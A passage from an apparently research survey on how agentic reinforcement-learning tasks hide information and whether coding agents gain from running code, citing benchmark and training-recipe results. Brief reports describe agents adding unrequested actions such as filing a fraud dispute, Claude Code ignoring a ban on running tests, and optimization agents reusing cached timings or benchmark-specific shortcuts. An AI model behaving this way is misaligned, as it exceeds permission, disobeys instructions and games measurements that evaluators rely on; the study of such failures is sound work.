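| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The four stronger models gathered information mostly in the first few steps and then almost stopped. That makes sense if the environment stays the same, but when conditions change, earlier observations lose some of their value and looking again can become worthwhile, as when a bank customer mentions something new halfway through a conversation. GPT-5 mini explored the most early on and needed the fewest steps in the games it won, though it won fewer games than most of the others on the two smaller grids.

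The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of any one kind of change. The four stronger models needed between 23 and 85 steps on average in the games they won, so a typical win was over before the change at step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied four sources of difficulty one at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, so a single game moves the result by 20 points. They found that moderate noise helped some models and frequent jumps helped GPT-5.2, but chance could explain both results. The instructions also warned the agents that the world might change and that observations might be wrong, which real tools rarely do. A grid game is also only a rough stand-in for a software tool whose limits or error messages change.

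### Searching for an answer

In a typical search task, the agent knows how web pages and search engines work and only has to find the answer. In BrowseComp, a benchmark of such tasks, the answers are short, but finding one may require visiting tens or even hundreds of websites. Hallinan and colleagues built their search environment from BrowseComp-Plus, a version in which all agents search the same fixed collection of documents.

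A question writer can create this difficulty by starting from the answer and working backwards. If there are a million pages and three independent clues that each fit one page in a hundred, any one clue leaves 10,000 candidates, while all three leave about one. The agent can check a candidate quickly, but finding the right one is hard because there may be no page that mentions all three clues in the question's words. The writer also has to avoid facts the model already remembers, because the agent could then answer without searching.

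A failed query is evidence too. Suppose the right document is in collection A with probability 0.6 and in collection B with probability 0.4, and a good query finds it 80% of the time if the agent searches the right collection. After one failure in A, the probability that the document is there drops to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.23

so the agent should now try B. But a planner could have worked this out beforehand. The plan "A, then B" finds the document 80% of the time, and no policy with two queries does better. More generally, if every failure looks the same and success ends the search, the agent only ever needs to know what to try after one failure, after two, and so on. A fixed list can contain all of that.

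Adapting helps when failures differ from one another. Suppose an agent is looking for a novel, and its first query returns only a review of a film based on the book. The review includes the novel's original title, which the agent can search for next. Another query might return only product listings, which suggests that the tool is wrong for this question. A plan made in advance could not cover every such clue, so an agent can do better on these tasks by making inferences at each step.

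It is hard to tell from agents' scores how much inference they do in these tasks. Hallinan and colleagues estimate that the questions take 15 to 30 searches on average, even with well-documented tools. GPT-5 made about seven searches and at best answered 28% of the questions correctly, so it may often have stopped too early. But accuracy and the number of calls don't show whether the model used the results of one query to choose the next. Researchers could test this by having the model write all its queries at the start and comparing its score with that of a model free to revise them.

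### Learning how a website behaves

Other browsing tasks require the agent to operate a site. WebArena, for example, tests agents on working copies of common kinds of website, such as a shop and a forum. The agent can usually see what information it needs, but it may not know what a button does or whether the site has saved a change.

In another invented case, an agent has to lower the price of every sold-out item in an online shop. It filters the list to show sold-out items, opens the first, changes the price, and goes back. On this site, going back clears the filter. Unless the agent notices that the list is longer and sets the filter again, it will reprice items that are in stock. A fixed plan that sets the filter again after every edit also works, though it adds a click each time. So when checking takes few steps, an agent can follow a cautious routine instead of inferring how the site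 behaves.

As with repositories, familiarity reduces what the agent has to find out. Many sites follow the same conventions, so a model's first guess about a menu is often right. The agent has much to learn only when a site departs from those conventions.

There is little evidence on this point. The search tools in *OpaqueToolsBench* have no forms, filters or buttons, so its results don't apply to websites. A success rate on a benchmark like WebArena isn't enough on its own, because an agent may also fail by misreading the page or planning badly. A better test would use two versions of the same site that behave differently and check whether the agent adapts its actions to each.

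### How the feedback compares with coding

In all these settings the agent gets some feedback immediately, but the settings differ in how reliable that feedback is and in what remains unknown until the end.

| Setting | Immediate feedback | Less reliable feedback | Open until the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Errors and printed values | Tests the agent wrote itself | Whether the hidden tests accept the patch |
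| Customer service | Records, and confirmation that a call worked | What the customer says or leaves out | Whether the database matches the required state |
| Search | The documents a query returns | A query that finds nothing | Whether the answer matches the stored one |

Requirements are most visible in search tasks because the conditions the answer must meet are in the question, so an agent can test a candidate answer against each clue. Unlike in software repair, the final check rarely adds a condition the agent couldn't have known about.

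In customer service tasks, the agent can find out part of what it needs to know by reading the bank's rules and asking the customer what they want. But the final database must match the required state, so any extra change fails the episode. Sierra reports that many models take the right actions and then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. The tool confirms that the dispute was filed, so the agent sees only successful calls even though the episode scores zero.

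## How much hidden variation do training mixtures contain?

Benchmarks show what kinds of variation a task can hide, but whether training rewards models for inferring that variation depends on which tasks developers train on and how often they repeat each one. Frontier laboratories disclose little about either. Most public evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights and from groups that build open task collections. Closed laboratories may use similar methods, but this is a guess based on the open recipes.

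### Turning repositories into tasks

A task in the SWE-bench format needs a real fix and tests that fail without it. SWE-Gym, a collection built for training, has about 2,400 such tasks from 11 repositories. Setting up repositories by hand is slow, so newer projects use agents. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent installed the software and ran the tests for pairs of issues and fixes from GitHub. The developers kept a task only if the original fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) automates the same process and provides 32,079 issue-based tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages.

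Other collections don't need an issue. R2E-Gym undoes commits, the saved changes in a project's history. SWE-smith puts new bugs into working code. According to *BugPilot* (2025), it changes code with fixed rules, has a language model rewrite a function, or has a model reverse an old pull request. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that, for the web framework Flask, collecting 11 tasks the SWE-bench way took about 207 minutes per task, while SWE-smith produced 267 tasks at about 11 seconds each.

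Less is hidden from the agent when a bug is inserted than when the issue is real. The agent doesn't know where the bug is, but the right behaviour is usually whatever the code did before, and the rest of the repository still depends on it. SWE-smith also creates no hidden tests, since its bugs break tests the project already has. Unless trainers remove those tests from the agent's copy, the agent can run them and learn exactly what its fix must do. *ORACLE-SWE* found that this was the most valuable information an agent could have.

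*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) aims for more realistic bugs by learning code transformations from past fixes and applying them to other repositories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes larger tasks. An agent picks a substantial feature in a working repository, deletes its code and tests, and writes a description of what is missing. The model in training must rebuild the feature, and hidden tests check the result. Reflection searched each repository for leftover copies of the deleted code, because a model that found one could copy it instead of rebuilding the feature.

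Some tasks now come from real use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) builds coding environments partly from employees' and outside partners' sessions with coding agents, keeping the most complex tasks and those the model did badly on.

### Building tools and search questions

For tool use, developers can generate the whole environment. DeepSeek's agent starts from a category such as travel planning, fills a database with information from the internet, and writes tools for querying it. It then writes a simple task, a solution, and a program that checks answers, and gradually makes the task harder. The solution is allowed to use only the tools, so the model can't succeed by reading the database directly.

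In one of these tasks, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants that day must have at least four stars and cost less than 350 yuan in total. The prompt states every condition and each tool has a description, so only the database's contents are hidden. An agent could list every city's hotels, restaurants and attractions in a fixed order and then search for a combination that fits, so the difficulty comes mainly from the number of combinations.

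Reflection's tool-use tasks contain more hidden variation. They involve 1,107 different tools, with about 62 available per task on average. In 59% of the tasks, the agent can ask a simulated user follow-up questions, and in some cases the user gives details only when asked.

For search tasks, DeepSeek's agents pick obscure people, places or things, explore them online, and turn what they find into questions. Several other agents then try to answer each question, and DeepSeek keeps it only if the reference answer is correct and all the other agents' answers are wrong. Reflection drops questions that a model can answer without searching. DeepSeek's rule also removes questions that a model can answer from memory, so both rules help keep the answer hidden.

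### What the technical reports disclose

Reported pools range from about 2,000 to about 800,000 tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes a model called ROME, used about 2,000 tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 software environments from thousands of repositories, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports about 120,000 environments for its coding agent. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports about 800,000 coding tasks, but that pool serves both reinforcement learning and an earlier stage of training.

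DeepSeek-V3.2 and Beam have some of the fuller accounts:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Task instances | 24,667 coding, 50,275 search, 5,908 code-interpreter and 4,417 general tool tasks | Nearly 1 million, selected from several million |
| Environments or tools | 1,827 environments for the general tasks | 1,107 tools in the tool-use tasks |
| Visits per task | No figure | No figure, but about 100 attempts per task on average |
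| Difficulty filter | General tasks need at least one success in 100 attempts | Removes tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves |
| Reward | Tests, checking programs and scores from a second model | Tests, answer checks and judges, with a cost for length |
| Random changes between visits | None described | Programming language and command-line access in contest problems; how tools appear to the agent in tool-use tasks |

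### Several attempts at the same instance

DeepSeek and Reflection both train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. It makes the same kind of group comparison as Golubev and colleagues' training loop:

1. The trainers pick one instance and start several identical copies of its environment. The hidden variable z has the same value in every copy.
2. The model works in each copy separately. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, and no attempt sees another's commands, results or score.
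3. The trainers score the attempts, make the group comparison and adjust the weights. DeepSeek limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any one token, and penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference version.
4. If the instance comes up again, the model starts from the same prompt with the same z. Whatever it retained from the first visit is in its weights.

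Developers can divide the same amount of computation differently between the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 16 tasks per update with 64 attempts at each. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 256 tasks with eight attempts at each.

An invented example shows how this affects the incentive to look things up. A hidden test requires one of two parameter names, A or B, and a nearby file shows which. In a group of eight attempts, four guess A without looking, and four read the file and get the name right. The table gives the average advantage of the four that read the file, using Golubev and colleagues' formula. The average for the four that guess is the same number with the opposite sign.

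| How the trainers set the name | Reading costs nothing | Reading costs 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −1 |
| A or B at random for each visit | +0.5 | 0 |
| A or B at random for each attempt | +0.58 | +0.57 |

(The last row assumes that two of the four guesses happen to be right.)

If the name is always A, all eight attempts succeed whether or not they read, so training does not favour reading. Even a tiny score deduction for reading then gives the attempts that read a full-sized penalty, because the formula divides a small difference in scores by an equally small standard deviation.

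Drawing the name again for each visit helps, but if reading is penalized, the readers lose as much advantage on visits with A as they gain on visits with B. Trainers can avoid this by not dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives readers an advantage of −0.005 on visits with A and about +0.5 on visits with B. They can also draw the name separately for each attempt so that the group comparison includes both A and B, though standard GRPO gives every attempt in a group the same instance.

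### When can the weights store the answer?

Memorizing a task's answer during reinforcement learning helps the model only if that task appears again. On its first attempt, the model hasn't yet learned anything from the task's reward, so any answer it remembers must come from earlier training.

When the task pool is small, training returns to each task often. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains on fresh attempts without reinforcement learning, cycling through 767 software tasks and reshuffling them after each pass. In He and colleagues' main experiments on mathematics with a Python tool, training made 256,000 visits to 10,240 tasks, or 25 visits per task, with eight attempts per visit.

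It is harder to estimate how often tasks were repeated in Beam's training. The model made over 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks, or roughly 100 per task. If each visit to a task used a group of eight attempts, that would be about 12 visits per task, but with groups of 64 it would be fewer than two. Some tasks would also differ from this average, because Reflection changed the mixture five times and added a harder set of software tasks late in the run.

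A large model can probably store thousands of short answers, since models already remember many fixes from pretraining. The reward signal probably limits memorization more than capacity does. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, and training can reinforce an answer only after the model has produced it, so a file path is easier to memorize than a patch that spans several files. If a pool has hundreds of thousands of tasks and each comes up once or twice, memorized answers probably account for little of the reward.

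The model can still memorize facts that many tasks share. SWE-Gym has about 220 issues for each of its 11 repositories, so even a single pass gives a model many chances to learn where each repository keeps its files. SWE-rebench V2 has about nine issues per repository, and DeepSeek has 2.4 general tasks per environment. Adding new repositories therefore does more to prevent this memorization than adding issues from existing repositories.

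All of this is inference from the size of the pools. Trainers could test it directly by changing a hidden fact in tasks a model has already trained on and checking whether the model still gives the old answer.

### What filtering removes

Developers remove most candidate tasks before training. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes running the untrained model on each task and dropping those that are too easy or too hard for it. ROME's developers selected their 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from about 60,000 candidates. These filters avoid wasting computation on groups of attempts that all get the same score.

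Difficulty filters can increase or reduce how much the agent has to infer. The model may always solve a task because its first guess is right, and removing such tasks makes look-ups more valuable on average in the rest. But a task it never solves may need an inference it can't yet make, and removing that task takes away the chance to learn how. A moderate pass rate doesn't show why a task is hard, because the model may be missing a fact or making coding mistakes. Filtering also shrinks the pool, so the remaining tasks repeat sooner.

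Developers also want environments to behave the same way every time. For its command-line tasks, Reflection required the reference solution to earn full reward in five out of five runs, and doing nothing to earn zero just as consistently. ROME's developers removed tasks that depend on outside services with rate limits or blocked addresses. These filters keep training from punishing correct work because of bad luck. But agents in real use do run into rate limits and broken services, and the filtered tasks give them less practice at recognizing these problems from an error message and changing their plan.

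The filters for unclear specifications are the most relevant to hidden requirements. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent on terminal tasks, treats a task as unusable if its tests enforce a requirement missing from the instructions, because the agent would lose reward for breaking a rule it never saw. GLM-5's developers instead added the necessary requirements to the prompt. The 1,000 expert-written repository tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) specify edge cases, exact interfaces and output formats, which leaves the agent less to infer, as in SWE-bench Pro.

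Reflection's rule for software tasks leaves more for the agent to infer. A judge looks for tests that accept only one of several reasonable solutions, but the task can stay if the repository's code, documentation or existing interfaces show which one is required. This removes requirements that the agent could not discover from any observation.

Reflection also varied how explicit its terminal prompts are. In one example, the agent has to merge two branches of a project. The short prompt asks it to preserve the changes from both, leave no uncommitted work and make the tests pass. The long prompt also forbids rewriting the project's history and requires tests for the new behaviour from each branch. The agent has to infer whatever a shorter prompt leaves out, although Reflection says that this is easy to do from context or common sense.

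### What randomization adds

Changing a task between visits creates hidden variation only if the prompt doesn't reveal the change. Reflection chooses Python or C++ at random for each contest problem, but the model has to be told which language to use, so this isn't hidden. In tool-use tasks, half the episodes describe every tool in the prompt. The other half provide only three functions, which list the available tools, describe a chosen one, and call it. The agent has to look up what it needs, but it can use the same routine every time.

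*ProgAgent* (2026) keeps each task the same but varies the amount of data, using one, two, four and eight times as many database rows. Each call returns a limited amount of data, so the agent needs more calls in the larger versions. As the data grew, DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% to 42% with one of three tool interfaces, but stayed above 87% with the other two. An agent that treats the first page of results as the complete list could fail on the larger versions, but a routine that requests pages until none remain would work on all of them.

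He and colleagues varied how the tools behave. In some of their environments, a Python tool keeps variables between calls, and in others it discards them. Some versions block a standard numerical library, and some cut off output after 200 characters. The same mathematics problem can appear with several of these tools. If the tool's description doesn't mention the difference, which affects which commands will work, the agent has to discover it by using the tool. These environments are closer to the bandit experiments than most of the other training tasks, although a single call may be enough to reveal how the tool behaves.

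### Does variety help in unfamiliar environments?

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks within an environment from adding environments that work by different rules. He et al. tested a similar distinction by varying the mixture of environments while keeping the number of environments at 64 and holding computation and the number of distinct tasks constant. The mixtures ranged from 64 variants of a single repository, with different tools, test output and so on, to eight variants of each of eight repositories.

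The researchers then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, which shares no repositories with the training set. Similar experiments with apps used tasks that required apps the model hadn't trained on. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Training environments | Software tasks in new repositories | Tasks using new apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 repository or app, 64 variants | 18.0 | 28.1 |
| 2, with 32 variants each | 22.4 | 32.8 |
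| 4, with 16 variants each | 25.2 | 35.6 |
| 8, with 8 variants each | 26.1 | 36.5 |

Success improves at every step, but by less each time. The model may have memorized SWE-bench repositories during pretraining, but every version started with the same pretraining, so memorization can't easily explain the differences.

He and colleagues also fitted curves of the form L = K·D^(−α) + L∞, where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of one kind of variety, and L∞ is the part of L that more variety can't remove. In their fits, doubling D removes about 26% of the reducible part of L for new repositories, apps and sites (α = 0.44), 18% for altered tools and feedback (α = 0.28), and 5% when only the content of the Python environments changes and the tools stay the same (α = 0.07). They claim only the order of these effects, since the exact values come from a small number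 of training runs.

He and colleagues varied the number of Python environments from 8 to 256 and say they used 256,000 different pairs of task and environment each time. But eight environments and 10,240 tasks can form only 81,920 pairs, so pairs must have repeated more often in the smaller pools. Some of the apparent benefit of variety in these experiments could therefore come from having less opportunity to memorize.

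*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar trend for tool use. As the number of training environments rose from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four types of benchmark task rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and the gains slowed after 500 environments. This is weaker evidence about variety, because new environments normally bring new tasks and the starting point had no training environments.

None of these scores shows that a model learned to infer hidden facts during a task. Training on eight repositories could teach it to investigate an unfamiliar project, but it could also teach it a search routine that works in more projects, or more knowledge about how programmers organize code. Beam's score on the search benchmark BrowseComp rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a long stretch of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, with no search or browsing tasks. What carried over could have been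 better reasoning, more persistence or better use of search results.

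## Do coding agents benefit from running code?

An agent learns about a software task by reading the repository and by running code. It can use execution feedback, meaning the test results, errors and printed values that a run returns, to correct mistakes it made while reading. But as in the earlier example of a bug with two possible causes, a run is worth doing only if the result can change what the agent submits. One way to measure the benefit of execution is to remove it and count how many issues the agent still fixes.

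### How often agents run tests

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) begins with 7,745 public records of SWE-bench attempts, covering four scaffolds and twelve models. Every combination of scaffold and model ran tests, with an overall average of 8.8 runs per task. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 18.7 runs per task, while Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0.

Test runs in the last third of an attempt passed more often than runs in the first third. For OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write more targeted tests as they come to understand the issue better. But a test written to reproduce a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it, so the pass rate would rise even if test results never changed an agent's plan.

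### Taking execution away

For the main experiment, the researchers took the first 100 issues from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. They used three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller open model. Each agent attempted each issue once at five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 attempts:

- **Prohibited.** The prompt forbids running tests and project scripts, and the environment lacks the libraries the project needs. The agent can still search and read files.
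- **One run** and **three runs.** The prompt sets a budget of one or three test runs, and an ordinary script costs 0.3 of a run.
- **Cost-aware.** The agent can run anything, but the prompt reminds it that each run has a cost.
- **Unrestricted.** The prompt sets no limit.

Resolve rates, in percent, were:

| Agent and benchmark | Prohibited | One run | Three runs | Cost-aware | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
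| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Letting the two commercial agents run code without restriction raised their resolve rate by an average of 1.25 points over prohibiting it, and made no difference on average for OpenCode. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and finished in about half the time. Codex used only 14% fewer tokens on Lite and 1% fewer on Verified, because test output was a small part of what it processed.

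The Prohibited agents still got plenty of feedback because they could open any file, so the experiment measures how much running code adds to reading it.

### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

None of the differences between Prohibited and Unrestricted is statistically significant, but with 100 issues per comparison, a moderate benefit could easily go undetected. On Verified, Claude Code solved nine issues only with execution and six only without it. These counts give a rough 95% interval of −5 to +11 points for the benefit of execution. Lin and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to see whether they could rule out a difference of five points or more in either direction. They could do so for only one of the six combinations of agent and benchmark, Codex on Verified.

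Pooling the four commercial comparisons gives a tighter estimate of the benefit of execution. Out of 400 pairs of attempts, the agents solved the issue only with execution in 21 and only without it in 16. If the pairs are independent, the interval for the average benefit is about −2 to +4 percentage points. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely for these agents on these issues, but a small one is quite possible.

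Claude Code also sometimes ignored the ban. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue under Prohibited, compared with about five under Unrestricted, though fewer than 0.4 of those 0.8 runs gave a usable result. The researchers therefore repeated the Verified runs with software blocking the test commands, and Claude Code solved 63 issues, compared with 67 under Unrestricted. On the 84 Verified issues where it had obeyed the ban completely, the gap was 4.8 points, or four issues. In both comparisons Claude Code did better when it could run code, by slightly more than the original three points.

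Claude Code's benefit from execution also varied with the size of the fix. On the 87 Verified issues where the original fix changed at most three separate stretches of code, it solved 64 with execution and 58 without, a gap of about seven percentage points. On the other 13 issues, it solved three with execution and six without. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output can disrupt the broader reasoning a large fix requires. This may be true, but a difference of three issues is weak evidence, and Codex solved the same number of the 13 either way. Claude Code's small overall gap may hide a moderate benefit on ordinary bugs.

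Chance also affects whether an attempt succeeds. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026), a newer version of Claude Code attempted each of 100 SWE-bench issues nine times, three times with each of three sets of tools. Average pass rates barely differed between the tool sets, but all nine attempts had the same outcome on only 74 issues. When each issue is attempted only once per setting, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, some issues will change outcome between settings for reasons unrelated to execution.

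The small model's results need even more caution. OpenCode did best in the one-run setting, solving 14% of the Lite issues versus 6% under Unrestricted. Lin and colleagues think that unrestricted test output filled the model's context window. As evidence, they note that OpenCode submitted non-empty patches for 74 Lite issues in the one-run setting but only 50 under Unrestricted.

But nothing enforced the budget. In the one-run setting, OpenCode started about 13 test runs per issue on Lite, compared with 11 under Unrestricted, and used more tokens. Too much test output therefore can't easily explain the difference. The wording of the prompt may have made the model more likely to finish a patch. Claude Code also started about six test runs per issue when its budget was one, so the budget settings show how agents respond to instructions about execution, not how much execution is best.

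### Why test runs changed so few outcomes

Across all three agents, the outcome was the same with and without execution in 547 of 600 pairs of attempts. To explain this, Lin and colleagues examined how the agents found faults, edited code and checked their patches.

When a commercial agent solved an issue both with and without execution, it edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either setting. This is nearly guaranteed, because a patch usually has to change the right file to pass the hidden tests. The issues that an agent failed both ways are more informative, and on those the commercial agents still edited a correct file 85% to 91% of the time, with a difference of less than two points between settings. Among the issues Claude Code solved both ways, only 49% of the code runs made before the first edit returned anything that pointed towards the fault.

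Memory may be part of the reason, since models can often name the faulty file from the issue alone. Running code may help more in an unfamiliar project, and one model ran more code when SchrodingerRepo disguised the repositories.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that memory explains their result, but neither is convincing. The first is that Claude Code wrote identical patches with and without execution on only 24% of issues, and Codex on 1%. This suggests that they were not reciting a stored patch word for word, but a model can remember which file to change, or the idea behind a fix, and write the code differently each time. The second is that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data ends before the release of Verified, but Verified is a selection from a 2023 benchmark built on even older public fixes.

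The commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of attempts, depending on the agent and setting. Many of those patches were presumably right the first time, and others were wrong in ways that the agent's tests didn't reveal. Among the issues that Claude Code failed in both settings and tested its patch for in the unrestricted attempt, 81% had at least one passing test run. For Codex, all 52 such issues did. This is a lenient standard, since the agent may have passed one test and failed another. Still, the result fits *ORACLE-SWE*'s finding that agents most need the exact requirement, which a test based on the agent's own reading of the issue can't supply.

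Agents may get more from a test if they first work out what the code should do. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes the model reason through the code at each stage. With this scaffold, MiniMax-M3 resolved 68% of a set of SWE-bench Pro issues. When the researchers removed only the step in which the model reasons about inputs and expected outputs before writing tests, the rate fell to 61%. Both versions wrote and ran tests, so the gain came from better tests rather than more access to execution.

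### Do agents' own tests help?

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks in a scaffold with a single command-line tool. The first 3,000 were public records from six models working with the standard prompt, which includes advice to test edge cases but no requirement to write new test files.

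GPT-5.2 created a test file in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most issues (74.4%) and created test files in 83.6% of its attempts. Because the models differ in ability, these figures don't show that writing tests is useless.

For the other 2,000 attempts, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They asked two models that wrote no new tests for many issues to write at least one test file, and told two that usually wrote tests not to create any.

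| Model | Change to the prompt | Issues solved before (of 500) | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't create test files | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't create test files | 300 | 291 | −33% |

The models often followed the new instruction. GPT-5.2 began writing tests on 93% of the issues, and Kimi stopped on 68%. No change in the number of issues solved was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2, 27 issues went from failure to success and 27 from success to failure, which could be ordinary variation between attempts.

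The losses for Kimi and DeepSeek could still reflect a real benefit from tests. Kimi's 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it solved 28 that it had previously failed and failed 49 that it had previously solved. It did slightly better than before on the remaining issues. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the issues were selected by how DeepSeek happened to behave, and it had written tests more often on issues it originally solved. The scaffold version or the service used to reach the model also changed between some of the original and new attempts.

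Chen and colleagues also examined the contents of the test files. An assertion checks a condition the agent has specified, such as whether a function returns 3, while a print statement can show the agent a value it did not know. Across five models, the files contained 44,196 print statements that displayed runtime information and only 8,796 assertions. Most of these prints showed function results, intermediate values or the contents of objects. Agents therefore often use a "test" to inspect the program, which is closer to discovering a hidden fact than to confirming that a finished patch works. We can't tell from these counts whether the agent then changed its plan because of what it saw.

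Agents told not to create test files could still run the project's existing tests or short commands. The experiment therefore measures the value of writing new test files, and doesn't rule out that running code helps in other ways.

### Is bug fixing a fair test?

SWE-bench issues are a fair test of whether current agents gain much from running code when they repair well-known Python projects, but the results are weak evidence about whether coding agents in general need to run code. Here, an agent can often find the fault by reading the code, the model may have seen the project in training, and running code can't reveal what the hidden tests require. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of bug fixing, and mention performance optimization as a case where execution may matter more.

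In training, an agent has more to gain from learning to use the results of running its code when its score depends on something it can measure but can't easily predict.

### Making software faster

The speed of a program depends partly on facts that aren't in its source code. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a set of 32 optimization tasks drawn from scientific software and supercomputing competitions, includes an example. Researchers changed only how they built and ran GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, and its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline. The five agents they studied rarely tried changing the build and mostly rewrote the computation instead.

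In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on applications made of many small programs that communicate over a network. They created 65 tasks by inserting known causes of slowness into seven such applications, and scored agents from 0 to 100 by how much of the lost speed they recovered. Nine combinations of scaffold and model attempted each task three times, and the best combination averaged 42.0. More than half of the 1,755 attempts scored zero, and in nearly half of those, the patch worked correctly but didn't make the application faster.

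In one case, an agent had all the relevant code but failed because it had no evidence of how that code behaved under load. A lock in a media application allowed only one request at a time to perform five look-ups. The agent read this code, decided that the look-ups were fast, and left it alone. Each look-up was fast, but under heavy traffic the requests had to queue for the lock, which made the application 141 times slower.

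The agents could run a script that simulated users, but the instructions didn't tell them to measure anything. Zhang and colleagues then gave Claude Code, running the model Qwen3.7-Max, a profiling tool that measures where a program spends its time. The agent scored 47.7, compared with 37.9 to 40.2 in three earlier rounds without the tool. This was only one round, and the score fell on two of the seven applications, but the overall score was well above the earlier range.

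*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) compares kinds of feedback more systematically. Its scaffold lets GPT-5.1 submit up to five versions of a program, returns feedback after each, and keeps the fastest correct one. The paper uses two benchmarks of real optimization tasks, GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the patch was correct, achieved at least 95% of a human expert's speedup, and passed a check for cheating.

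| Feedback between submissions | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (the standard OpenHands scaffold) | 19.6 | 26 |
| Running time | 29.4 | 46 |
| Running time and test results | 20.6 | 46 |
| Running time and profiler summary | 34.4 | 57 |
| All three | 39.2 | 74 |

Test results alone made more patches correct but didn't help the agent match expert speedups. The profiler summary did help with speedups, because it showed which functions were using the time. Each benchmark had around 100 tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance. But using all three kinds of feedback roughly doubled or nearly tripled the success of the standard scaffold.

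More attempts can't explain the whole gain. When Deng and colleagues ran the standard scaffold five times and used the hidden tests to pick the best result, it reached only 26.5% on GSO and 68% on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

This comparison shows that agents that can run code often fail to collect the evidence they need. It doesn't compare agents with and without execution, because OpenHands could also run code. In another test, the agent received only prompt instructions on how to use a profiler, and it reached 16.7% on GSO and 44% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The full scaffold works better at least partly because it takes the measurement for the agent and summarizes the result.

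Measured speed can also reward the wrong behaviour. An early version of Deng and colleagues' timing-only agent often saved the result of the first run and reused it in later timed runs. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) reports that some large speedups came from shortcuts specific to the benchmark. It supplements timing with hidden correctness tests and an audit of how the agent worked.

### Setting up a project

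To install a project and make its tests run, an agent needs compatible versions of the language, libraries and system tools. The instructions may be incomplete or out of date, and an installation error often shows what is missing.

*HerAgent* (2026) compares several methods on 122 repositories. GPT-5 wrote set-ups without trying them out and succeeded on 30 repositories, with five attempts at each. Two agents that build the project and respond to errors succeeded on 109 and 110. On another set of 50 repositories, a script written by a language model worked for 5, two specialized agents succeeded on 33 and 41, and AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, succeeded on 4. The specialized agents also had better instructions and procedures, so execution doesn't explain the whole difference.

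An experiment in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) changes fewer things at once. Its set-up agent produced working environments for 44 repositories, but for only 11 when the researchers removed the stage where it improves its commands over several rounds. Letting it read only ordinary text files reduced the number from 44 to 15, so it needed good instructions as well as a chance to correct its mistakes.

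Both gaps are far larger than the difference of a few points between bug-fixing agents with and without execution. An agent setting up a project can also check most of the requirement itself, because the goal is largely for the project to build and its tests to run.

Terminal tasks, such as repairing a server or converting files, are similar, but an experimenter can't forbid execution because the tasks require running commands. A fairer comparison would have one agent write a complete script in advance and let another choose each command after seeing the last result. This would measure the value of feedback while still letting both agents act.

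### Numerical work and machine learning

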